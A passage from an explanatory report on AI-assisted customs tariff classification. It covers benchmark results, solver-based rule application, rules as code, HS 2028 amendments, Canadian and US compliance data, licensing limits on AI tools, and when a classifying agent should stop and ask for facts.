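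Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the system with a film for phone screens. The listing describes it as "hydrogel film" made of thermoplastic polyurethane, a plastic. The first stage extracts the product's attributes and records that it is a self-adhesive film. The second retrieves headings for plastic film, other plastic articles and telephone parts. After loading the notes, the system chooses heading 3919, which covers self-adhesive plastic film. It then selects 3919.90 because the product is not in narrow rolls.

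The result is convincing, but the quoted listing does not mention an adhesive. The first stage inferred the adhesive, probably correctly, and every later stage relied on that inference. The explanation also overstates the role of the notes. The heading texts nearly settle the classification, because heading 3919 names self-adhesive film, while the competing headings cover "other" film and "other" articles of plastics. The answer key apparently puts this film in 3926.90, so the benchmark would count the system's own demonstration as an error.

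On HSCodeComp, the first of the three codes matched the answer key at six digits for 64.2 percent of products, and at least one of the three matched for 78.3 percent, a difference of about 89 products. A broker who reviewed all three codes would therefore see the matching code more often than someone who accepted the first, but would still have to recognize it.

Supplying the notes did not ensure that the model used them as the experts had. In 102 of the 158 errors at the heading level, the note stage kept the heading in the answer key but ranked another first. The audit of the labels found some of those answer-key headings doubtful. The PLA filament was a clearer failure. Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to the note stage giving too little prominence to form. Note 6, which decides the filament's heading, is a definition, so it does not fit neatly into any of their three types of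 clause. If the system stored it as an ordinary inclusion, the model may not have recognized that the note could rule out a heading.

The paper gives no scores for the same model without the workflow or with stages removed one at a time. Its results show clearly where errors occur, but not how much the typed clauses or the delayed loading of notes improved accuracy.

### Separating facts from logic

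Another approach is to have the language model decide whether each condition of a rule is met and leave the logic to a conventional program. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, tested this on hearsay, a rule of evidence that restricts the use of statements made outside court. In simplified form, their rule is:

hearsay = statement AND made out of court AND offered to prove that what it asserts is true

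In one example, a police officer asks Martin whether he punched James, and Martin smiles and nods. The model judges that the nod is a statement, that Martin made it outside court, and that it is offered to prove that he punched James. A program called a solver, which cannot skip a condition or treat "and" as "or", then checks that all the conditions hold and returns "hearsay".

The researchers also defined opposite conditions, such as "in court" and "out of court", to make the model consider both. The table gives F1 scores on 94 statements for this method and for just showing the model a few solved examples.

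| Model | Solved examples | Conditions and solver |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.714 | 0.929 |
| o3-mini | 0.740 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.699 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.734 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.744 | 0.697 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.701 |

The method greatly improved o1, but four of the six models did worse. The published score for o3-mini does not match its reported precision and recall, which give 0.800. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found every hearsay statement, but it labeled about 76 of the 94 statements as hearsay when only 41 were. The solver applied the formula correctly to conditions that the model had too readily judged to be met.

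Lan and colleagues cite this paper to support their claim that vague descriptions make rules hard for agents to apply, but the experiment did not vary how vague the rule was. Computer scientists, not lawyers, wrote the conditions, so some errors may also come from how they translated the law.

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested a wider range of models and tasks. Eleven models identified hearsay, judged whether a scientific method served a given task, and checked statements about eligibility for clinical trials. Average F1 rose from 75.2 percent with solved examples to 79.8 percent with conditions and a solver. Adding the opposite conditions, which had seemed very useful for o1, lowered the average to 74.8 percent. When the model, rather than the solver, drew the final conclusion from the conditions, the score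 was 70.1 percent.

The solver barely improved the hearsay score, which was 75.9 percent with it and 75.2 percent without it. The difficult part of hearsay is deciding why someone is offering a statement as evidence, which a solver cannot do. On clinical trials, the solver raised the score from 54.5 to 74.4 percent, but the logic was trivial because the model had already decided whether the statement followed from the eligibility criteria, and the solver only passed that decision on. Much of the gain probably came from preventing the model from changing its answer in an extra step.

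These results suggest using a solver for tariffs when an agent knows the facts but misapplies nested exceptions or priorities. The solver would reliably apply the rule on gear boxes once the agent had established that heading 8483 covers them, but it would not determine whether a half case is a camera case. Sadowski and Chudziak warn that models extract a condition inconsistently when its description is vague, though they did not measure this effect separately.

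### Rules as code

Rules as code are rules in a form that a computer can execute. Software of this kind already applies rules on credit, insurance, welfare and pensions. Part of Note 2 to Chapter 39 could look like this:

```
check_note_2(product):
    if product is a solution of chapter 39 plastics
       in a volatile organic solvent
       and product is not a collodion
       and solvent_percent_by_weight > 50:
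           return heading 3208        # exact limit

    if JUDGE(product, "similar to a monopod, bipod or tripod"):
           return heading 9620        # still a judgment

    return "no exclusion found here"
```

The first exclusion becomes exact when it is written as code. Every computer that runs the code will return the same heading for a given composition, and a solution with exactly 50 percent solvent will stay in Chapter 39. The note makes an exception for collodions, which are solutions of cellulose nitrate.

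The second exclusion specifies exactly where excluded goods are classified, but someone still has to decide whether a bendable phone stand is similar to a tripod. A person, a language model or a list of past rulings could supply the answer. A programmer could also replace the question with a test, such as whether the product has legs and holds a camera or phone. The code would then run without any judgment because the programmer would already have made one that is not in the law.

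Code also has to distinguish a false condition from an unknown one. The formal standard that Sadowski and Chudziak use treats a missing fact as unknown, while many databases would treat it as false. This made little difference in their tests, because a rule with an unconfirmed condition did not apply either way. The distinction matters more for exclusions. If a seller does not state the percentage of solvent and the code treats the exclusion's condition as false, the product stays in Chapter 39. A safer program would return "unknown" and prompt for the percentage.

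### Who decides what the code means

Writing thousands of rules by hand takes a lot of work, so Xia and colleagues use a language model to extract exclusions from the tariff and its commentary. The model therefore interprets the law once, before any product is classified. They describe checking only that the category codes and destinations are valid, which would not catch a condition that is too broad or too narrow.

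Suppose the model extracts the thickness rule in heading 3916 and misreads "any cross-sectional dimension exceeds 1 mm" as "all dimensions exceed 1 mm". The graph would exclude the 0.8 by 1.2 mm filament from the heading every time. Repeated runs would agree, as would different models using the same graph, so the disagreement that usually signals an unclear rule would disappear.

A stored interpretation of a rule is at least easier to inspect than thousands of separate answers. Two tariff specialists could encode the same notes independently and compare the results. Differences might indicate unclear wording. Each encoded rule should include its original text, date and legal status, so that a reviewer can distinguish a binding note from an explanatory one. Terms that require judgment, such as "similar", should remain marked as such.

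Experts can make a private encoding more accurate, but they cannot give it legal force. If customs interprets "similar articles" more broadly than the definition in a company's software, the importer cannot rely on that definition. Only a legislature or a body with delegated powers can make an encoding's interpretation binding. A government that adopted an official encoding would also have to specify whether the code or the prose prevails when they conflict.

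### Redrafting the tariff

Changing the law itself can resolve an ambiguity for everyone who uses it. The next opportunity at the international level is HS 2028, which takes effect on January 1, 2028. The WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* says the preceding review ran from July 2019 to June 2025, a year longer than usual because of the pandemic. If a product raised a new problem at the start of that review, any new wording to address it will take effect more than eight years later.

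The WCO's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026) reports 299 sets of changes, which create six headings and 428 subheadings and delete five headings and 172 subheadings. The WCO attributes the amendments to changes in trade, technology and regulation, so only some are likely to concern unclear wording.

One change meant to settle disputes concerns dietary supplements. Vitamin capsules can resemble both food preparations (heading 2106) and medicines (heading 3004). Freight News' *HS 2028 amends the classification of dietary supplements* reports that neither the current HS nor its Explanatory Notes defines supplements comprehensively, and that the WCO wants to reduce the risk of litigation. It describes supplements as concentrated sources of nutrients or other substances with "a nutritional or physiological effect". Many medicines also have a physiological effect, so a definition needs a further test,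 such as the dose or whether the product treats a disease.

The previous edition, HS 2022, shows the value and limits of such changes. It introduced heading 8524 for flat panel display modules, which could otherwise be classified as parts of many different devices. A note to Chapter 85 defines these modules and gives heading 8524 priority over every other heading. But the note also excludes modules that have taken on the character of other goods, and deciding whether a module has done so still takes judgment.

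Readers also have to notice that the rules changed. HSCodeComp's answer key puts an OLED display assembly for a Xiaomi phone in 8517.79, with telephone parts. Zhang and colleagues prefer 8524.92, under the newer heading. The right answer depends on whether the assembly has features that the note excludes, but an expert who relied on a pre-2022 ruling would not think to check.

Drafters can make smaller changes that would remove ambiguities and make conditions easier to find, while leaving lists open so that "similar" can still cover new products. They can repeat a condition next to each group of goods it governs, as heading 3907 does with "in primary forms", or place a cross-reference beside a heading that a distant note restricts. "At least one cross-sectional dimension" would be clearer than "any". A percentage limit for ingredients in flavored tea would make the wording more precise, but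 it would also change the law and could affect the duty on existing products.

International amendments then have to enter national law. USITC's *New Section 1205 Webpage* describes the commission's role in aligning the US tariff with the HS. Until that process is complete, an agent has to apply the existing US text, even if the new international wording is clearer.

The transition will also allow a more direct test of drafting. Researchers could give an agent the same fully described supplements under the 2022 and 2028 texts, with an answer key for each. They would need to supply both texts in the same way, so that the agent did not remember one better than the other. If the old text produced more disagreement and more wrong answers, unclear wording would be a likely cause. Errors that persisted under a precise definition would more likely come from how the agent uses the rules.

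## Disagreement, error and AI use in customs practice

People misclassify goods too. The best-known estimate of how often is 20 percent, from the Auditor General of Canada's *Customs Duties* (2017). That figure comes from the border agency's own checks of specific goods over 15 years and applies only to those goods. Grainger cites the Auditor General for a broader claim, that importers misclassified 20 percent of the goods they brought into Canada in the 2015–16 fiscal year.

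### What the 20 percent measures

The agency selected some imports by statistical sampling and others because it suspected a problem, often one that affected the duty. The audit gives a single error rate for both groups. Targeted checks normally find more errors than random ones, so the rate for all Canadian imports may well have been below 20 percent.

The auditors also tried to compare codes with the descriptions on import forms. They took 2.5 million records from the first three months of 2016, but had to set aside 1.1 million because importers had listed many kinds of goods under one code. Of the other 1.4 million, 74 percent had descriptions with too little detail to judge the code. Almost 30,000 were described only as "sets" or "kits". The auditors could check the remaining records, roughly 364,000 or 15 percent of the original sample.

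According to the border agency, officials need invoices or product specifications to establish what a shipment contained. An AI agent with only the forms would usually lack the facts it needed, however clear the tariff was.

Brokers handled 68 percent of the transactions, but the agency did not measure individual brokers' accuracy, so the audit cannot show whether professional classifiers make fewer mistakes than importers. The experts' 95 percent score on HSCodeComp does not show this either, because it comes from products on which experts had already agreed.

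### Newer checks in Canada

More recent figures come from the Canada Border Services Agency's results page, *Trade compliance verification*. The agency updated the page on October 30, 2026, according to GHY International's *CBSA Releases October 2026 Trade Compliance Verification Priorities and Results (Updated)* (2026). Each case concerns one company that the agency chose to examine.

| Goods | Cases closed | Cases in error | Share in error |
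|---|---|---|---|
| LED lamps, first round | 26 | 24 | 92% |
| LED lamps, second round | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| Bags, first and second rounds | 60 | 44 | 73% |
| Bags, third round | 28 | 25 | 89% |
| Gloves, first and second rounds | 49 | 40 | 82% |
| Gloves, third round | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Frozen desserts | 31 | 19 | 61% |
| Spent fowl (old laying hens) | 19 | 5 | 26% |

These rates are much higher than 20 percent, but they don't show that Canadian importers have become less accurate, because the agency picks goods and companies that it considers risky. A case also normally covers a company's imports over a whole year, so a company found in error may have classified most of its shipments correctly.

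The agency does not give the causes of the errors, but the corrected codes offer some clues. Most of the misclassified bags moved to another code within heading 4202, so the meaning of "similar containers" was probably not the main problem. The gloves ended up in several chapters, including those for plastics, rubber, leather and textiles, which suggests mistakes about material.

Unclear wording more plausibly explains the errors with LED lamps. Most of the misclassified lamps moved from heading 8539, which covers bulbs, to heading 9405, which covers light fittings. In everyday English, "lamp" can mean either, and until 2022 both headings used the word "lamps". Heading 9405 in the current HS uses "luminaires" instead, which removes the ambiguity from the heading, but a seller may still describe a desk light as an "LED lamp".

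Error rates are also a poor guide to cost. Spent fowl had the lowest share of cases in error, but the agency assessed 196 million Canadian dollars on them, nearly three times as much as on all the other goods in the table combined. Other chicken is subject to import quotas, with very high duties above the limit. The correct code depends on what kind of bird the meat came from, which is a question of fact.

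### Unclear rules, carelessness and evasion

Grainger spoke with nine senior specialists in industry, customs administrations and international organizations, and lists the classification problems they described. Some concern the limits of a category, such as whether a food supplement for kidney patients is a medicine, or whether a shoe is a sports shoe. Processed foods and chemicals are often hard to classify because a recipe or laboratory test is missing. Mistakes also occur when a classifier chooses "other" without noticing a more specific code, or misses a code added in a new edition of the HS. Grainger does not estimate how common each problem is.

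Carelessness can produce very high error rates even when the wording is not difficult. Trade Treasury Payments' *Request for information issued by the US Customs and Border Protection* describes a luxury retailer whose consultants reviewed 3,500 products and found that 98 percent were wrongly classified for the US market. The retailer had mostly reused its European suppliers' codes without consulting the US tariff. Many of the errors may have been only in the national digits, because Europe and the United States share the first six. The account comes from the consultants' side, and its figure is not evidence of a typical error rate.

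Deliberate misdeclaration is harder to measure because an importer can present it as an honest reading. Lawful planning changes the goods or the supply chain. For example, a company can import unroasted coffee into the European Union and roast it there to avoid the duty on roasted coffee. Declaring roasted coffee as unroasted would be false. An importer who chooses the code with the lower duty for a borderline product falls between these two cases. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About the New Customs Enforcement Realities* (2026) warns that higher tariffs increase the incentive to take aggressive positions. Governments have responded with more checks. KPMG (2025) reports that the US proclamation raising aluminum tariffs also directed CBP to prioritize reviewing how importers classify aluminum goods.

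Misunderstandings should sometimes raise the duty and sometimes lower it, while evasion should nearly always lower it, so the direction of errors can help separate the two. In 2014–15, importers in Canada made about 200,000 corrections that led to refunds worth $136 million, and about 20,000 that led to extra payments worth $55 million. The Auditor General of Canada suspected that some importers were exploiting the rules, which allowed changes for up to four years. But even an honest importer has more reason to look for overpayments than for underpayments, so the imbalance is weak evidence of evasion. The corrections also covered more than tariff codes. A random sample of shipments, with each error sorted by direction and cause, would be much more informative.

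### What a disputed code can cost

The blend of green tea and roasted rice described at the start shows what an importer can gain or lose. Under the 2026 US tariff, flavored green tea in small packs has a duty of 6.4 percent, while CBP's ruling of that year puts the blend among prepared cereal foods, at 14 percent. For a shipment worth $10,000:

flavored tea: $10,000 × 0.064 = $640

prepared cereal food: $10,000 × 0.14 = $1,400

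The difference is $760, before any additional duties under Chapter 99. An importer that declared the blend as tea in good faith would owe this amount, and could also face a penalty if it had been careless. Under section 592 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the maximum penalty is normally twice the unpaid duty for negligence, or $1,520 here, and four times for gross negligence. For fraud, it can reach the full domestic value of the goods.

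The difference in duty can be larger. The Canada Border Services Agency warns that some frozen desserts declared under tariff item 2105.00.10 belong in 2105.00.92, where the duty can be as high as 277 percent.

### How customs settles a boundary

Some disputes can be settled by supplying a missing fact. When the Canadian agency suspects an error, it can send a "compliance validation letter" that gives the importer 30 days to provide more information. If the wording is still unclear once the facts are known, somebody with authority has to decide what it means.

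Before shipping goods, an importer can ask customs for a ruling on how it will classify them. In the United States, an importer that has already entered the goods can protest within 180 days after CBP makes its final assessment. If CBP denies the protest, the importer can sue in the Court of International Trade and then appeal to the Federal Circuit. This can be very slow; in *Outer Circle*, the Federal Circuit ruled on the insulated bottle wraps more than 12 years after they arrived.

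Countries can also disagree about the six-digit codes they share. They can take these disagreements to the WCO's Harmonized System Committee. According to the Council of the European Union, the committee decides classification questions by simple majority, and the EU and its member states share one vote. The committee can therefore adopt a code even when many customs authorities read the heading differently.

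The World Customs Organization's Harmonized System Committee made 66 classification decisions at its 75th session (*HSC Provisionally Adopts the Recommendation for HS 2028 Amendments at 75th Session*) and 40 at its 76th, in September 2025 (*Harmonized System Committee Concludes its 76th Session with Remarkable Outcomes*). These counts cover only the questions that reach the committee, so they don't measure how often countries disagree.

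Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Harmonized System Committee Notes Achievements* explains that a committee decision can become a published classification opinion or a change to the Explanatory Notes, and that the committee also considers amendments to the legal text. At its September 2025 session, the committee created 21 opinions, deleted two and amended the notes twice. An agent that uses a saved copy of this material therefore needs regular updates even when the headings stay the same.

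The European Union has its own committee for questions that arise among its members. EY's *Customs Code Committee Summary Reports* lists the cases on the committee's agenda for March 2–4, 2026, including an interactive electronic toy, a virtual reality set, decorative items with an LED strip and an aluminum vacuum cleaner hose. Several look like familiar classification problems. The hose, for instance, could be a part of a machine or an article of aluminum, and the decorative items combine an ornament with a light.

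### AI in customs offices and companies

Customs authorities have worked on AI classification for several years. In a 2024 study summarized by Zhang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues worked with the Korea Customs Service on a system that suggests codes and retrieves past rulings to explain them. In a test on 925 difficult subheadings, the correct code was among the system's first three suggestions 93.9 percent of the time. The system learned from past decisions and does not work through the interpretive rules and notes, so it may do well on goods that resemble earlier ones and badly on new kinds of product.

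Zhang and colleagues' system shows what Chinese customs is interested in, since three of the seven researchers work for customs offices in Shanghai. The paper describes the system as "production-grade" and refers to several production releases. The system gives arguments for and against each of its three suggested codes. If the description does not clearly point to one of the national eight-digit codes, it stops at six digits and flags the ambiguity. The paper reports benchmark scores but no results from customs work, such as how often officers overrule the system or whether declarations become more accurate.

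Companies are also introducing AI tools, though not all of them classify goods. DHL's TradeNavigator answers questions about a customer's customs data, according to The STAT Trade Times' *DHL launches AI tool TradeNavigator for customs data* (2026). In February 2026, the logistics company Flexport announced agents that manage customs work and prepare tariff refunds. PYMNTS's *Flexport Debuts AI Tool to Streamline Tariff Refunds* (2026) quotes Flexport's claim that errors in customs filings are "at an all-time high", but the company sells a remedy for those errors. Neither announcement is evidence of how accurately AI classifies goods.

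### Who may classify and who is liable

In the United States, an AI tool can affect who needs a license. On January 16, 2026, CBP ruled on an unlicensed foreign company whose platform connected importers with customs brokers. Importers could enter a product's name, material and use, and an AI tool suggested codes. The tool could return more codes when the information was less specific.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, CBP allowed a platform's tool to suggest tariff codes of up to six digits. If the tool gave eight or ten digits to customers who had hired a broker through the platform, the company would be directing how those customers prepared their customs entries, which requires a license. In *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, Finn (2026) describes a narrow exception for tools that offer general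 guidance, operate separately from brokerage services and carry a meaningful disclaimer.

The six-digit limit is based on what counts as preparing an entry and has little to do with where classification is difficult. On HSCodeComp, about 71 percent of the best agent's errors were already present at six digits. An unlicensed tool may therefore lawfully give an importer the wrong heading, and a licensed broker who checked only the remaining digits would miss the mistake.

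The importer remains responsible whatever tool it uses, as Diaz Trade Law's *Even AI Needs a License* points out. Section 484 of the Tariff Act requires importers to use "reasonable care" when classifying goods. Thomson Reuters' *AI and Reasonable Care in Trade Compliance* concludes that a licensed broker or the importer must make the final decision and that the law requires human involvement. Thomson Reuters sells trade software, and its summary goes somewhat further than the ruling, which concerned an unlicensed company serving others. An importer does not need a license to classify its own goods, with or without AI. It must be able to show that it took care, and a record of the headings, notes and rulings it consulted would be better evidence than an AI tool's confidence score.

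Brokers have a separate duty of "responsible supervision and control". US federal regulations (eCFR) define this as the degree of supervision "necessary to ensure the proper transaction of the customs business of a broker". *AI in Customs Brokerage*, an article by the software vendor TariffLens, attributes to CBP a statement that a broker "relying solely on AI output for tariff classification" is probably failing in this duty. That would be a natural reading of the regulation, but it leaves open how much checking is enough. A broker who approves hundreds of AI suggestions a day without opening the legal notes is not really supervising the work.

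### Stopping, asking and referring

A reliable agent should not give a complete code when the facts or the law support only part of one. It should identify the phrase or fact that the answer depends on, list the competing codes and classify the goods only to the last level those codes share. Its next step depends on whether the facts or the law left the rest of the code unresolved.

| Product | What is undecided | Last level supported | Next step |
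|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk green tea, no weight given | Whether the package exceeds 3 kg | Heading 0902 | Ask for the weight |
| Tires with only the brand given | The type of vehicle | Heading 4011 | Ask for the vehicle type |
| HDMI cable | Whether it counts as coaxial cable | Heading 8544 | Give both subheadings and refer to a specialist |
| Half case for a camera | Whether "camera cases" covers it | None, since the codes are in different chapters | Give both codes and consider requesting a ruling |

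Stopping early helps least with disputes like the last one, because the competing codes differ starting at the first digit. An importer still has to declare a code, so the agent should explain both readings and the duty under each.

Some existing systems let a model leave part of the code blank. In *Generative AI and Machine Learning Collaboration for Container Dwell Time Prediction* (2026), which uses HS codes to predict how long containers stay in a port, the prompt allows an empty value at two, four or six digits. The model must also list the words it relied on and label the cargo information as valid, insufficient or invalid. This is a sensible way to record missing facts, but there is no label for an unclear rule. A full description of the camera half case would count as valid information, and the model could not record a second defensible code.

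*Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* measured the effect of stopping before the full code. The researchers used 4,671 cargo descriptions from the port of Busan and a small model that assigns a probability to each digit. When a digit's probability fell below a set threshold, they kept only the levels of the code completed before that digit. For "Pirelli brand tyres", the model gave the heading a probability close to 1, but the probability fell to 0.33 at the digit that depends on the type of vehicle.

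| Threshold | Share of predictions cut short | Correct level withheld | Wrong level withheld | Wrong minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 46 | 130 | +84 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 360 | 508 | +148 |
| 0.7 | 31% | 600 | 707 | +107 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 929 | 814 | −115 |
| 0.9 | 51% | 1,413 | 869 | −544 |

A threshold of 0.6 looks best if withholding a correct answer is as bad as giving a wrong one. In customs, a wrong code is often worse. If *w* is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the cost of withholding a correct one, the value of a threshold is:

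value = *w* × wrong levels withheld − correct levels withheld

The best threshold in the table is 0.7 for *w* = 2, 0.8 for *w* = 5 and 0.9 for *w* = 10. At a threshold of 0.9, a person would have to complete half of all the codes.

The answer key for these results came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is an important limitation. For the Pirelli tires, Gemini inferred from the brand that they were for passenger cars, so the "correct" answer was itself a guess. The examples the researchers analyze also involve missing or unfamiliar product information, not vague rules. An agent that consistently misreads a heading may be highly confident and never stop. A reviewer also can't tell from low confidence whether to ask the seller for a fact or a specialist for an interpretation.

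How often an agent should refer cases to a person also depends on the value of the shipment. For the silicone bracelet priced at $1.71, the two disputed codes had duty rates of zero and 5.3 percent in CBP's 2014 decision, a difference of about nine cents. Expert labeling for HSCodeComp cost $1.38 per product, so referring a single bracelet to a person would make no sense. For a shipment of 10,000 bracelets, the same review could change the duty by about $906.
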